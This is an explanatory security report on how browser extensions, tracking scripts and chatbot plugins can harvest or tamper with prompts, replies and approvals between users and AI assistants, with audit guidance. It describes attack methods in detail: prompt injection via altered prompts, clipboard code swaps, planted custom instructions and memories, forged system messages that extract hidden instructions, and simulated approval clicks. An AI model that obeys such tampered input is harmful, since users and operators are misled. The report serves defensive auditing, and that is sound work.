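# Integrity of the Channel Between a User and an AI Assistant in the Browser

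## How a message travels between the user and the assistant

Many people use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini through a web browser on a computer. They type a message, or prompt, into a box on the assistant's website, and the reply appears underneath a few words at a time. Other software runs in the same page. Browser extensions, the add-on programs that people install to block advertisements or manage passwords, can read and change web pages. The assistant's website also loads scripts from analytics and advertising companies. Some of this software can read the conversation, and some can alter the prompt that the assistant receives or the reply that the user sees.

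The channel is everything a message passes through between the user's hands and eyes and the assistant's servers. It has integrity if each side receives what the other sent. Attacks on this kind of channel affected banks before AI companies. Criminals planted code in customers' browsers that altered a transfer after the customer typed it, while the screen still showed the original payee and amount. Security engineers named this a man-in-the-browser attack, meaning that hostile code in the browser alters what a site and its user exchange. AI assistants have the same weakness, and their messages are longer and more personal than bank transfers. Some assistants, called browser agents, can also click, type and navigate in the user's browser, and they may ask for permission through a page that other code can edit.

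### From the keyboard to the model

Suppose a programmer types a request to an assistant for a Python script that saves visitors' comments to a database. The operating system, such as Windows or macOS, registers each key press and hands it to the window in front, which is the browser. The browser passes the key press to the process that runs the assistant's page. There it becomes an event, a signal that any script in the page can listen for. The letter then appears in the prompt box.

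The prompt box is part of the DOM (Document Object Model), the browser's live model of a page. When a site loads, the browser uses the site's code to build a tree of elements, with a branch for each button, paragraph and text box, and draws the screen from that tree. Scripts can read or change any element, and the screen updates to match. Chat websites rely on this to add each new piece of a reply without reloading the page.

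When the programmer presses Enter, the page's own script reads the text out of the box, adds an identifier for the conversation and passes the result to the browser. The browser attaches the cookie that identifies the logged-in account, encrypts the request and sends it to the assistant's server. The prompt is readable text until the browser encrypts it.

On the server, the provider combines the prompt with its own standing instructions, the conversation so far and any "memories" from earlier chats, according to *Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026), a study of 20 popular chatbots. The model therefore always receives more text than the user typed. Some of it comes from account settings, such as ChatGPT's Custom Instructions, which attaches a text of the user's choice to every prompt. *Beware EviLLM* (Ryu, Chung and colleagues, 2026) found that in June 2025 anyone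 with access to the account could rewrite that text from another machine, even one on another continent, and the owner would receive no alert. Someone who steals the login can therefore influence every answer without access to the user's browser. This is a failure of account security and needs different defences from an attack in the browser, though the victim would notice much the same symptoms.

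### Back to the screen and the clipboard

The model produces its reply in small pieces, and the server streams them as they come. The browser decrypts each piece, the page's script adds it to the DOM as a paragraph or a block of code, and the browser paints it. The user reads the rendered DOM, which matches the server's message only if nothing else has edited the DOM.

Most chatbots also generate a short page title from the user's prompt and give each chat its own web address. Tracking scripts have long collected page titles, which are headlines on a news site but summaries of the user's question on a chatbot site. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) tested 42 chatbot sites in May 2026 and traced where this information went. Twenty-one sites sent conversation titles to tracking companies, and nine sent the prompt word for word.

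Replies often travel one stage further. Ryu and colleagues, who study programmers, follow the generated code to the clipboard and then into the programmer's editor. When the programmer in the example clicks the "copy" button above the code block, a script sets the text that goes onto the clipboard. The browser doesn't require that text to match the code on the screen.

### Whose code runs in the page

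Browsers keep websites apart by origin, the combination of scheme (such as https), host name and port. A script in a page from one origin cannot read a page from another, so a news site in one tab cannot read the assistant's page in the next. But a script runs with the origin of the page that loads it, whoever wrote it. A third-party script, which is code from another company that a website loads into its own page, can therefore read the DOM just as the site's own code can.

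Jazlan and colleagues observed this among the 20 chatbots they tested. Four used Microsoft Clarity, a session-replay service that records what a page displayed so that the site's operator can review the visit later. Clarity received both the test prompt, "pregnancy test near me", and readable parts of the answers from three of them (Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn). The researchers saw no readable conversation text sent from the fourth, Microsoft's own Copilot. Isolation by origin also doesn't protect the text when the site itself sends it to another origin. Genspark displayed a Google map in a separate frame, which kept Google's origin and could not read the chat, but Genspark had included the full prompt in the address it loaded the map from.

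Extensions get in another way, through content scripts, which are the parts of an extension that run inside a web page. According to Google's *Content scripts*, the reference page for extension developers, these scripts can read the pages a browser visits, change them and pass information back to the rest of the extension. An extension can have its content script start before any of the page's own scripts, so the site can't set up protections first.

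By default, a content script runs in an "isolated world", where it and the page's scripts cannot see each other's variables and functions. Both still work on the same DOM, so the content script can listen for key presses, read the prompt box and rewrite a reply. The *Extensions Security FAQ* of Chromium, the open-source project on which Google builds Chrome, says that isolation is not intended as a boundary protecting the page from the extension. Its main purpose is to prevent conflicts between the two programs' variable names, and what little protection it gives goes to the extension.

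A content script can also run in the page's own context, or "main world". There it shares the page's variables and functions, including the function that sends the page's requests, so it can see or change a prompt after the text has left the input box. Chrome has supported this since version 111, Firefox since 128 and Safari since 18, according to the documentation of Extension.js, a toolkit for building extensions. A script in the main world loses direct access to the extension's special interfaces, so it has to communicate with the rest of the extension through another script in the isolated world.

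An extension's host permissions, which give it the right to act on a named set of sites, determine whether it can do any of this on a given site. Chrome describes them to the user at installation with a warning such as "Read and change your data on", followed by the site's name. A narrower permission, activeTab, gives access to a page only after the user invokes the extension there. An extension with access to a site can also monitor that site's network requests if it requests the right interface. Chrome shows no further warning for this, on the reasoning that the user has already agreed to let the extension read everything on the site. Chromium warns that after an extension is removed, scripts already in a page may keep running until the user leaves or refreshes it.

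### Where encryption ends

HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, hides the message from everyone on the network between browser and server. It also lets the browser establish with reasonable certainty that it has reached the true server. Ryu and colleagues examined the whole route for places to attack and judged tampering in transit very hard because of these protections.

Encryption protects messages only while they travel between the browser and the server. In the page, prompts and replies have to be readable so that the user can write and read them. Content scripts and third-party scripts work with this readable text, and the encrypted connection stays intact while they do so. The secure-connection icon in the address bar shows that the browser has reached the right server, but not what else is in the page.

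On some computers the encryption stops even earlier. Antivirus programs, school filters and corporate monitoring tools can install their own root certificate, which makes the browser accept them as a stand-in for any website. They then decrypt the traffic, inspect it and encrypt it again, so an employer's filter may well be part of the channel on a company laptop. Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ* explains that Chrome still shows its normal connection icon, because it assumes that whoever installed the certificate consented to the interception.

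### The order of power

Software on a computer runs at different levels of privilege, four of which matter here. Each level can read and change what happens on the levels below it, but a lower level cannot reliably verify what a higher one is doing.

The operating system and the programs that run on it are at the top. A program that runs under the user's account can do whatever the user can do, including altering the browser's files and reading its data. Chromium's developers exclude such attacks from Chrome's threat model, the list of attackers a product is meant to withstand, because no application could defend against them. *Browser Security Bugs that Aren't*, by Microsoft's Edge team, describes how an ordinary Windows program can use three calls to the system to load its own code into another program running at the same level, such as the browser. The administrator of a managed work computer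 has comparable power and can install Chrome extensions without the employee seeing a permission prompt.

The message then passes through the browser. Extensions generally cannot read or change the browser's internal pages, such as the settings page, but they can alter some preferences, including the proxy and the default search engine, through interfaces the browser provides. The browser's designers assume that web pages may be malicious. A Chromium document on compromised renderers describes what Chrome tries to protect even after an attacker has taken complete control of a renderer, the process that runs a page.

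Extensions have more privilege than the page and less than the browser. A website can send the browser a Content Security Policy, which lists the places from which its page may load code, but Chrome lets extensions bypass it. Extensions can also remove that policy and other security instructions from the site's responses.

The page and every script it has loaded have the lowest privileges, which is a problem for an AI assistant whose interface is a web page. If the assistant's website detects something odd and displays a warning, an extension with access to the site can delete that warning from the DOM like any other element.

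### Harvesting, tampering and three things that can fail

Five terms describe what can go wrong on this path.

- Harvesting is copying prompts and replies without changing them. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (2025) documents an extension that sent each prompt to its maker's server, which logged the text and forwarded the user to the real Perplexity, an AI search service, where the expected answer appeared.
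- Tampering is changing a prompt, a reply or an approval so that one side receives what the other did not send. An extension that adds a sentence to a prompt on its way out is tampering.
- Prompt integrity means that the assistant receives exactly what the user entered. It fails if the programmer asks for a database script and the assistant receives the same request plus an instruction to leave out the safety checks.
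- Reply integrity means that the user sees and copies exactly what the assistant produced. It fails if the copy button delivers different code from the code on the screen.
- Approval authenticity means that a recorded "yes" came from the user and referred to the action then carried out. It fails if a browser agent asks whether to send a payment and an extension presses "Allow".

Ryu and colleagues built a browser extension that implements the copy-button case. It sent each prompt unchanged to ChatGPT and, at the same time, to a second model, instructed to write vulnerable code, on their own server. The user saw ChatGPT's genuine answer, but pressing "copy" put the second model's code on the clipboard if each answer contained exactly one code block and both blocks were in the same programming language. Otherwise, the extension left the genuine code alone. It needed only clipboard access, a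 content script on the ChatGPT page and a connection to the outside server.

That was a laboratory demonstration, whereas the evidence for harvesting comes from live websites. Much of it involves no malicious intent. Bekos and colleagues conclude that the tracking scripts collected conversations inadvertently, using the same methods they use everywhere else. The distinction may not matter much to the person whose medical question ended up with an advertising company, but it matters to an auditor, because a search for malicious code alone would have missed those scripts.

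An approval is harder to forge convincingly than a line of text, but Chrome's debugger permission gives an extension much of what it needs to do so. The extension can automate any website, and Chromium's developers write that this may include interactions that normally require a person to use Chrome's own features.

The user also cannot be sure who is answering. Chromium's developers say that trustworthy security indicators can appear only in the strip at the top of the browser window, and that the page controls almost everything in the area below. The assistant's answers, warnings and "Allow" buttons normally appear in that lower area.

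The assistant also can't be sure who wrote a prompt. Its server can check that a request comes from a logged-in account over an intact connection, but a prompt that an extension has just rewritten passes both checks. The model has no better way to detect the change. OpenAI trains its models to give priority to the system's instructions, then the developer's, then the user's, then anything returned by a tool such as a web search. A tampered prompt arrives with the user's rank, so the model would treat it like any other instruction from the user. An ordinary web page lacks a trusted path, which is a direct link between a person and a trusted component that other software can neither imitate nor alter.

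Indirect prompt injection is a separate problem, in which the hostile text sits in content that the assistant reads, such as a web page or an email. It can happen even when the channel is intact, and the model has to recognise that the text is not an instruction from its user. When someone tampers with the channel, the hostile text arrives in the user's own message, so the model has no sign that the user didn't write it.

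### Why browser makers allow it

Google usually does not treat an extension's ability to rewrite ChatGPT's answers as a security hole. If the extension has permission for the site, Chromium's developers call the access "working as intended", and they count only access without permission as a bug. They applied the same rule when Elderson (2026) asked on the Chromium extensions mailing list whether capturing a page's full contents and identity tokens through a badly configured sandbox might be an exception. Oliver Dunk replied that scraping a page on which one runs a content script "sounds like intended behavior".

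Chromium's developers give several reasons for allowing extensions this access, mainly that it is useful. A password manager has to read and fill in passwords, and they argue that almost any kind of data has a legitimate use in some extension. Some extensions also need to override a page's own restrictions to work. The developers add that the user has to grant access before an extension can use it. In their view, running in the page's main world adds no new power, because an extension with access to the site can already read and change everything there. As a second defence outside the browser, they rely on the Chrome Web Store's rules on the use of personal data and on Google's automated and manual reviews of extensions.

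Malicious extensions are also hard to tell from well-intentioned ones, as Google's engineers recognised when they designed the system (Chromium Blog, *Security in Depth*, 2009). For example, *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) presents a research extension, BITE, whose content scripts watch for prompts and replies on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, extract the text from the DOM and ask the user to reflect on it. A harvesting extension would need the same access and could use much the same code. The two differ in where the text goes afterwards and whether the user agreed to that, which a browser can't determine from the permission.

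These reasons make sense for password managers and ad blockers. The consent argument looks weaker for a conversation, because the user consents once, to a whole site, and the words "read and change your data" do not suggest an extension that edits one line of an answer six months later. Still, a browser that stopped extensions from changing pages would break many useful programs, and nothing in the documentation suggests that Google plans to do this.

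The rule has limits. Chromium's developers accept that indirect prompt injection may be a security issue in Chrome's own AI features if it leads to unintended actions or leaks information. The browser's own components are also off limits to extensions. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, considers it expected behaviour for an extension to influence a website, but a serious security risk for one to influence part of the browser itself. Unit 42 managed to do this with Chrome's built-in Gemini panel.

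## Finding the places where a prompt or a reply can be changed

An auditor who suspects that something on a laptop is interfering with an employee's ChatGPT conversations has to look in different places depending on where the interference happens. Text that an extension adds to a prompt may appear in the chat history, but if the extension replaces text the employee has copied to the clipboard, the replacement never reaches the assistant's server, and the only evidence is in the file where the employee pasted it. It therefore makes sense to follow the message's path and ask at each point what the user would notice, what the server would receive and what evidence would remain for an investigator.

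### The address bar and the prompt box

Some prompts start outside the assistant's page. Chrome lets an extension replace the address bar's search engine, so that a question typed there goes to a site the extension's developer chose. Perplexity's official extension uses this setting to send questions straight to Perplexity. The harvesting extension described in *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* used the same setting to send questions through its maker's server first, which neither the user nor Perplexity had any reason to notice. The researchers found the extra stop in a test machine's network logs, where an unfamiliar address appeared just before Perplexity's.

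A content script in the assistant's page can read the prompt box without changing what the user sees or what the server receives. The only trace is the copy leaving the computer, usually through the extension's background code, so it doesn't appear among the page's own requests in the browser's developer tools. Supersonic AI, an email assistant in the same study, worked this way in Gmail and Outlook. Its content script read each email the user opened, and its background code sent the text to the developer's server even if the user never pressed any of the extension's buttons. One captured message contained a LinkedIn verification code.

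A script that can read the prompt box can also write in it. It can add a sentence to the user's prompt, or enter a whole prompt and trigger the send button. An addition that appears while the user is still typing is easy to spot, so an attacker would more likely make it at the moment of sending. The user may still notice it afterwards, because the provider stores the prompt it received and the page later displays the stored conversation. Ryu and colleagues list keeping the changed prompt out of the chat window as a practical problem for the attacker. An extension can remove the extra sentence from the DOM, but only in the browser where it runs, so opening the same chat on a phone should show what the server received.

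### LayerX's Man-in-the-Prompt tests

In July 2025 LayerX, a company that sells browser security software, published tests of this kind of attack under the name "Man-in-the-Prompt". LayerX lists ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and DeepSeek as affected, along with the internal assistants companies build for their staff, and it published demonstrations for ChatGPT and Gemini. In both demonstrations, the extension entered its own prompts under the user's login and did not alter a message the user was writing.

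The ChatGPT extension received a question from a remote server, opened ChatGPT in a background tab, entered the question and copied the answer to an outside log. It then deleted the chat, so a user who checked the history afterwards would find nothing on any device. OpenAI's server would have received an ordinary prompt from a logged-in account, then an ordinary request to delete the chat. If any evidence survived, it would be in OpenAI's records, which the user normally can't inspect.

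LayerX's Gemini test used the assistant that Google places at the side of Gmail, Docs and Meet for paying organisations. LayerX calls it a side panel, but this version is part of the web page's DOM, not the browser's own frame, so the extension could enter prompts in it even when the panel was closed or hidden. Gemini can draw on everything the user has permission to open, including files colleagues have shared. An extension with access to Gmail could already copy the email on the screen. With Gemini, according to LayerX, it could ask for a list of all the company's customers or a summary of recent calls, and Gemini would do the searching. Any record of the question would show the employee's name.

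LayerX's claim that its ChatGPT extension had no permissions is true only in a narrow sense. An extension's manifest, the file in which the developer declares what it needs, has separate entries for the browser functions the extension wants to use, its host permissions and the sites where its content scripts run. A developer can leave out the first two and still name ChatGPT as a site for a content script, which LayerX probably did. Chrome's warning about reading and changing data on a site also covers such a script.

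LayerX overstates its case when it writes that any browser extension can read or write a prompt. Elsewhere in the same report, it accurately limits the claim to extensions "with scripting access to the DOM". A colour picker with no access to chatgpt.com, for example, could not read or write a prompt there. An administrator who checks only the functions an extension requests would rate LayerX's extension as harmless, but one who also checks where its content scripts run would flag it.

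According to SecurityWeek's *Browser Extensions Pose Serious Threat to Gen-AI Tools Handling Sensitive Data*, LayerX reported its findings to Google, which did not consider them a software vulnerability. LayerX agreed that they didn't call for an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws. The attacker also has to get the user to install an extension first. LayerX recommends that companies monitor activity in the DOM and judge extensions by their behaviour, which is close to what its own product does. The technical finding is still hard to dispute, since it follows from Google's documentation of content scripts. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that researchers have since manipulated assistants built into browsers as well.

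### The functions that carry the messages

A chat page sends prompts and receives replies by calling functions that the browser provides, mainly fetch and XMLHttpRequest. A script in the page's main world can replace these with its own versions. When the page's code calls a function by its usual name, the replacement copies or changes the message and then passes it to the real function to send. The page still gets a normal answer.

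Koi, a company that sells protection against malicious extensions, found that Urban VPN Proxy, a free browser extension, harvested AI conversations on a large scale. The extension had a separate script for each assistant it targeted, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Each script wrapped fetch() and XMLHttpRequest, which pages use to make network requests, so every request and response on the page went through the extension's code before the browser displayed anything. The script picked out the prompts, replies, times and conversation identifiers, which the extension sent to its maker's servers. The scripts ran whether or not the VPN was connected.

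Urban VPN copied messages without changing them, but code in this position could also alter them. Such changes would be harder to notice than a change in the prompt box, because chat pages usually display a sent message without waiting for the server to return it. The user would see the prompt as typed while the server received a different one, and the difference would appear only when the page next loaded the conversation from the server.

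An altered reply would be worse because the page's code would receive the false text as though it had come from the server. The screen, the copy button and any check the page ran on the reply would all use the same false text. The provider's stored copy would still be genuine, so a user could discover the change by loading the chat without the extension, but little else would reveal it. The substitute functions exist only in the page's memory and vanish when the tab closes, so an investigator has to examine the extension's files or observe it while it runs.

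### Network rules and security headers

Extensions can also act on a request after it has left the page's code. Under Manifest V3, the current version of Chrome's extension platform, they mostly do this through declarativeNetRequest, an interface that lets an extension give the browser rules to apply. According to Chromium's definition of the interface, a rule can block a request, allow it, redirect it, move it from an unencrypted address to an encrypted one, or modify its headers, which are the labels and instructions that travel with a message. No rule can edit the body of a request, which is normally where the prompt is, so a rule by itself can't add a sentence to what the user wrote.

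Rules can do harm indirectly, though. A redirect can send a request to a different server. A header rule can remove the site's Content Security Policy, which makes it easier to load additional hostile code. The page would look the same to the user, and the assistant's server, which sent the right policy, could not directly detect that the browser had discarded it.

Google originally planned to prevent extensions from making sites less secure by removing headers such as Content Security Policy. Maddock (2019) quoted this plan in *Request for clarification on Manifest V3 CSP Header Modifications*. Jiang (2020), in *Header modification available on Stable in M85*, announced that extensions could add, set or remove request and response headers. Developers were still asking about limits in May 2022, in a mailing-list thread titled *declaratkveNetRequest modifyHeaders doesnt work at all*. A member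 of Chrome's developer relations team replied that, according to the engineers, they had not built the planned restrictions and did not intend to.

According to the same reply, Chrome's developer tools did not display every change that a rule had made, so an auditor who checked the headers there might have thought the policy was in place when the browser was no longer applying it. Reading the rules themselves is safer. An extension's package contains the rules that come with it, but the extension can also add rules while it runs.

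Attackers already switch off protections of this general kind. Cubbins (2026), in *19 browser extensions were caught stripping browser security to steal passwords*, reported on Chrome and Edge extensions that disabled security controls to inject code and take saved logins. These extensions targeted passwords, not conversations, but injected code that can read a password field can also read a prompt box.

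### The reply on the screen

The simplest way to change a reply is to edit the DOM after the page displays it. Browsers can notify a script whenever part of a page changes, so the script can act as the words arrive. Suppose the assistant recommends one software library and an extension replaces the name with another. The user sees a fluent answer in the assistant's usual typeface and has nothing to compare it with, while the genuine reply remains on the server.

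This mismatch can show up if the user asks a follow-up question about the substituted library, because the model has its original answer in its context and its response would probably not fit the question. Delay is another possible sign. Ryu and colleagues point out that an attacker who analyses each reply before changing it risks slowing it down noticeably, so they generated their altered code at the same time as the genuine answer. Reloading the page doesn't help while the extension is installed, because the script can make the same edit again. As with prompts, the reliable check is to open the chat on a device without the extension.

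An extension store's review might catch such a program before anyone installs it. *A Study on Malicious Browser Extensions in 2025* (2025) includes a test extension of 50 to 60 lines that alters the content of web pages. The study concluded that Chrome's store would not let it through, because changing the DOM triggers a review, but Mozilla's Firefox store published it when its description presented it as an interface improvement. This was a single test, and many legitimate extensions in Chrome's store change the DOM, so the result is weak evidence that Chrome's review would stop a better disguised extension.

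### The clipboard

Ryu and colleagues' extension swapped the code behind ChatGPT's copy button but left the screen and OpenAI's record of the conversation unchanged. Most participants in a small user study did not notice the swap. Such a swap is relatively easy to investigate, because the pasted code stays in the project's files and the genuine version stays in the chat history.

Comparing the two by eye can miss a change. Ryu and colleagues show that some characters look nearly identical on screen but behave differently in a program. For instance, a full-width semicolon could replace an ordinary one in a line meant to filter out dangerous input. A comparison tool would catch this if the reference copy comes from a browser without the extension. Selecting the code by hand avoids a swap tied to the copy button, but a script can also change text during an ordinary copy.

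### Settings and memory that outlast the conversation

Removing a hostile extension ends most of these effects but doesn't undo changes to the user's account. Ryu and colleagues changed ChatGPT's Custom Instructions through a stolen login, but an extension with access to the settings page could presumably fill in that form as it fills in the prompt box. The change would then apply on all the user's devices, including the phone used as a clean comparison above.

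ChatGPT did not display the instructions during normal conversation, so the user had to open the settings to find them. The server received them as the account owner's wishes. The user might notice a pattern in the answers. When Ryu and colleagues planted instructions asking for insecure code in January 2025, the GPT-4o model obeyed some, ignored others and sometimes obeyed but added a warning about the flaw. Further instructions could suppress the warning or rename the flaw. One reply told the user about a "classic banana overload vulnerability", which ought to prompt any programmer to check the code.

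Assistants that remember facts between chats have a similar weakness, which can be exploited without an extension. *19 Chrome and Edge Extensions Deliver a Wallet Drainer and Credential-Stealing Payloads* (Zanki, 2026) is the security company Socket's report on the extensions that Cubbins described. Its web page has a link that opens Claude with a prompt already written, which asks for a summary and then asks Claude to keep the site's domain in its memory for future citations. This is marketing, and a reader who looks at the prompt can see the request. But the text comes from an outside company, is sent under the reader's name, and is meant to influence later conversations that have nothing to do with the article. A memory entry secretly planted by an extension would work the same way. In either case, users can find the entry in their list of saved memories if they know where to look.

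### Chat widgets on ordinary websites

A user with no browser extensions may still be talking through other companies' code, because the site's operator decides which third-party scripts to load. On a shop's or a university's website, the chat box in the corner is often a third-party product, known as a chatbot plugin. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) examined 17 of these plugins and found them on 10,417 websites in an August 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and on 17,474 in the April 2025 snapshot. The sites included those of local governments, charities and international airports. In a manual check of 200 sites, only 125 had a chatbot that answered.

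Seven of the plugins were made for WordPress, the most common software for building websites, and pass the visitor's messages from the site's own server to a model provider such as OpenAI. The other ten are commercial products that also send everything through the plugin company's servers. The visitor can't tell the difference from the chat box, which shows the shop's name and colours either way.

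Chatbot software has to send the model the conversation history with every new question. Kaya and colleagues' main finding is that eight of the plugins, used by about 8,000 of the sites, stored this history in the visitor's browser. Their servers did not check that it was genuine when the browser sent it back, so anyone who controlled the browser could rewrite what the chatbot had said earlier. In seven of the eight plugins, they could also insert messages marked as coming from the system, which models treat as the operator's instructions.

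The researchers tested the effect on 300 randomly chosen sites using the most popular plugin by asking each chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions. A plain request succeeded on 1% of the sites, a request with a forged system message on 56%, and a request with a forged earlier reply from the chatbot on 55%. They also built a simulated sales assistant and tried to make it write a computer program, which was not part of its job. Five OpenAI models with loosely worded instructions complied in 49 of 50 trials when a forged system message supported the request, and in none of 50 when the same text arrived as an ordinary user message. When the operator's instructions explicitly ruled out coding, the forged messages still worked in 12 of 50 trials.

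Newer models may resist better, but the fault is in the plugin. A server that accepts a visitor's text labelled as the operator's bypasses the ranking of instructions that providers train their models to follow.

Kaya and colleagues considered a hostile visitor who abuses a shop's chatbot for free computing or to extract secrets. The same gap matters for an honest visitor. If the chatbot has told a customer that returns are free for 30 days, an extension or another script in the page could change that message to 90 days in the next request, and the model would reply based on the changed version. The customer might still see the original message above an answer that contradicts it.

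The shop would also have trouble finding out afterwards what its chatbot had been told, because none of the eight plugins showed the forged text in the operator's dashboard. For three of them, though, the text appeared in the model provider's logs, which the operator can open with its own account.

Kaya and colleagues propose that the server either keep the history itself or add a digital signature to each message, using a secret key that the browser never receives, so that a forged message fails the check. They reported the problem to all eight developers in October 2024. The developer of the most popular plugin, which ran on about half of the affected sites, moved the history to its server by December. The second most popular plugin continued to accept altered histories because some customers' workflows rely on changing messages, though it now logs a warning. The other six developers had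 not responded or had not fixed the problem when the study appeared. Both remedies protect only earlier messages, so a new prompt that a script enters in the visitor's name would still arrive as a genuine message.

### Useful tools with the same access

All the techniques so far also have honest uses, which makes an audit difficult. *LLM-for-X* (Teufelberger, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a writing tool that predates LayerX's tests by more than a year, was designed to let people select text in any program, press a shortcut and have a language model correct or translate it. To use the chat subscriptions that people already had, its browser extension opened ChatGPT, Gemini or Mistral in a background window. It found the prompt box, inserted the request and simulated pressing Enter or clicking the send button. It then read the DOM at short intervals until the reply stopped changing.

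LayerX's ChatGPT demonstration did much the same, except that its questions came from a remote server, the answers went to one, and the extension deleted the chat at the end. In LLM-for-X, the user asked for each action and received the result. Fourteen people tried the tool and edited text significantly faster with it than with ChatGPT's own website.

If a chat site changed its layout, the extension searched for the prompt box again and, if that failed, asked the user to point to it. Rearranging a page to keep such code out would therefore gain a site little time. The tool could also insert a reply into another program as simulated key presses, which the program would treat as the user's own typing. A click on an "Allow" button can be simulated in the same way, giving approval without the user's consent.

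The research extension BITE only needed to read text, not change it. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* reports a trial in which eight people used the extension for two weeks and it captured 182 of their conversations. It also read emails they opened in Gmail. When an email seemed related to something they had earlier asked an assistant about, such as a trip they had since booked, the extension asked them to rate the assistant's answer again, and their trust ratings tended to fall.

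The researchers demonstrated the extension to each participant in a video call and went through a consent form. Browsing history stayed in the browser until the participant agreed to share a particular part of it. Even so, some of the conversation text may have left the participants' computers. The paper describes the language model that sorted conversations by topic as running on the device, but also as part of the "backend". The model had 70 billion parameters, which is far too large for most laptops. If the text did go to a research server, BITE would have looked much like a harvesting extension to an auditor who saw conversations leaving the browser.

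LayerX names Prompt Archer, Prompt Manager and PromptFolder as apparently legitimate browser extensions that save people's prompts and insert them into chat pages. The Chrome Web Store's *ModHeader* page advertises a tool for changing headers, with an "advanced" editor for Content Security Policy. Web developers have good reason to want one because they need to test how their sites behave under different policies.

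An auditor therefore can't judge an extension by its permissions or rely on its published explanations. Urban VPN's consent prompt described its access to AI chats as protection, but Koi found in the company's privacy policy that it disclosed the prompts for marketing analytics. The auditor can get better evidence by running the extension and checking which servers it contacts, whether it acts when the user hasn't asked it to, and whether it hides what it did, as LayerX's extension did by deleting the chat.

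### What to look for at each point

Several of the signs below depend on comparing a conversation with the same conversation on a device without extensions. "None" in the middle column means the message arrives unchanged, although someone may have copied it.

| Point of change | Property broken | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|
| Address bar sends questions through another server | None if the server only copies | Changed search engine in the settings; an unfamiliar address just before the assistant opens |
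| Script reads the prompt box | None | Nothing on screen; traffic from the extension to an outside server |
| Script adds to a prompt or sends its own | Prompt integrity | Extra text or an unknown chat in the history, unless the script deletes it |
| Script simulates a click on "Allow" | Approval authenticity | An action that the user does not remember approving |
| Substitute network functions in the page | Prompt or reply integrity; none if they only copy | The stored conversation differs from what the user saw |
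| Network rules redirect requests or remove security headers | None directly; the page loses protection against other code | Nothing on the page; rules in the extension's package |
| Script rewrites the reply on screen | Reply integrity | The reply reads differently on a clean device; follow-up answers do not fit |
| Script swaps copied text | Reply integrity | Pasted text differs from the screen, sometimes by one look-alike character |
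| Altered custom instructions or saved memories | Prompt integrity | Unfamiliar text in the account settings; the same oddity in many answers |
| Forged history in a website's chat widget | Prompt and reply integrity | Answers that contradict earlier messages; forged text in the model provider's logs, if the operator can open them |

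## Estimating how likely it is that hostile code is on the page

Checking every row of that table on every computer would take an auditor weeks, so it helps to know how often extensions turn out to be hostile. Researchers have studied this since about 2010, mostly in the Chrome Web Store because it is the largest extension store. Nobody seems to have published the figure an auditor would want most, the chance that an extension is reading or changing a particular person's AI chats. Researchers have instead counted extensions with exploitable bugs, extensions that Google removed for malware, and the users who had installed them. Since 2025, security companies have also recorded several thefts of AI chats. An auditor can make a rough estimate from these findings if they keep track of what each figure measures.

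### Early studies of bugs and malware

The first studies were about honest developers who made mistakes. In 2010 a Firefox extension ran with all of the user's privileges, so it could read the user's files and start other programs. Barth, Saxena and Boodman (2010), in *Protecting Browsers from Extension Vulnerabilities*, analysed 25 popular extensions and found that 88% did not need all of these privileges. A hostile website that exploited a bug in one of those extensions gained the unneeded privileges too.

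Chrome launched its own extension platform in 2009, with narrower permissions and isolated worlds for content scripts. Carlini, Felt and Wagner (2012), in *An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture*, tested how well these protections worked on 100 extensions from June 2011, the 50 most popular and 50 chosen at random. They used each extension while watching its network traffic, read its source code, and built attacks to confirm the flaws. They found 70 vulnerabilities in 40 of the extensions. In 27 extensions, an attacker could take over the core, the part that holds all the extension's permissions. The popular extensions were no safer than the random ones (22 were vulnerable, compared with 18).

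Most of these flaws required an attacker on the same network, such as public Wi-Fi, because the extension had loaded code or data over an unencrypted connection. Carlini and colleagues proposed banning such practices and expected Chrome to adopt some of the bans, so their 40% figure is too old to apply to extensions in 2026. But a bug in a well-meant extension that can read the assistant's page may still let an outsider read it too. Developers were also slow to fix the flaws. Of the 32 the researchers could contact, 19 had repaired their extensions by February 2012, and two of the unrepaired extensions were Google's own.

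*Trends and Lessons from Three Years Fighting Malicious Extensions* (Jagpal, Dingle and colleagues, 2015) reports that Google's review system, WebEval, detected 9,523 malicious extensions over three years, nearly 10% of all those submitted to the store. Google removed half of the malware within 25 minutes of its creation, before many people could have installed it, and fewer than 100 extensions escaped immediate detection. The share of submissions that are malicious is therefore a poor guide to how much malware is on people's computers, which depends on the few malicious extensions that get through. The paper puts WebEval's detection rate at 96.5%, but that rate can only include malware that somebody eventually recognised.

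### Altered pages in 2014

The best large measurement of pages altered in people's browsers comes from *Ad Injection at Scale*, a 2015 study by Thomas, Bursztein and colleagues of ad injectors, programs that insert their own advertisements into other companies' pages. From June to September 2014, the researchers added a small script to some of Google's pages. It compared the links, scripts and frames in the DOM with what Google had put there and reported any that did not belong. It covered 102 million page views from a random sample of people using Chrome, Firefox and Internet Explorer on desktop computers.

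One study found an ad injector at 5.5% of the IP addresses that visited Google each day. An address can serve a whole household or office, so this isn't exactly the share of people affected, but the researchers estimated that it represented tens of millions of users. They then ran more than a million extensions and 25 million Windows programs to see which ones injected ads. They identified 50,870 Chrome extensions, 38% of them outright malware, and 34,407 Windows programs. Google had already disabled most of the extensions, but 192 were still active, with more than 14 million users in total. Google disabled those after the researchers reported them.

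Some injectors inserted fake results into Google searches, styled to match the page, and pushed the genuine results off the screen. This is tampering with a reply, although the reply was a list of links and not a chatbot's paragraph. Injection was also profitable, and the most common injector, Superfish, reportedly earned more than $35 million in 2013.

The 5.5% figure can't be applied to AI chats. The script ran only on Google's sites, and browsers, extension stores and the advertising business have changed since 2014. The method would also miss the kind of change that matters most in a chat, because it checked links, scripts and frames but not ordinary text. An extension that replaced one product name with another in a sentence would have gone undetected.

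Facebook later looked for malicious extensions from the website's side as well. *Malicious Browser Extensions at Scale* (DeKoven, Savage and colleagues, 2017) reports that the company found more than 1,700 with different code in six weeks, though many may have been variants of the same few programs. Large websites can evidently detect some of what extensions do to their pages.

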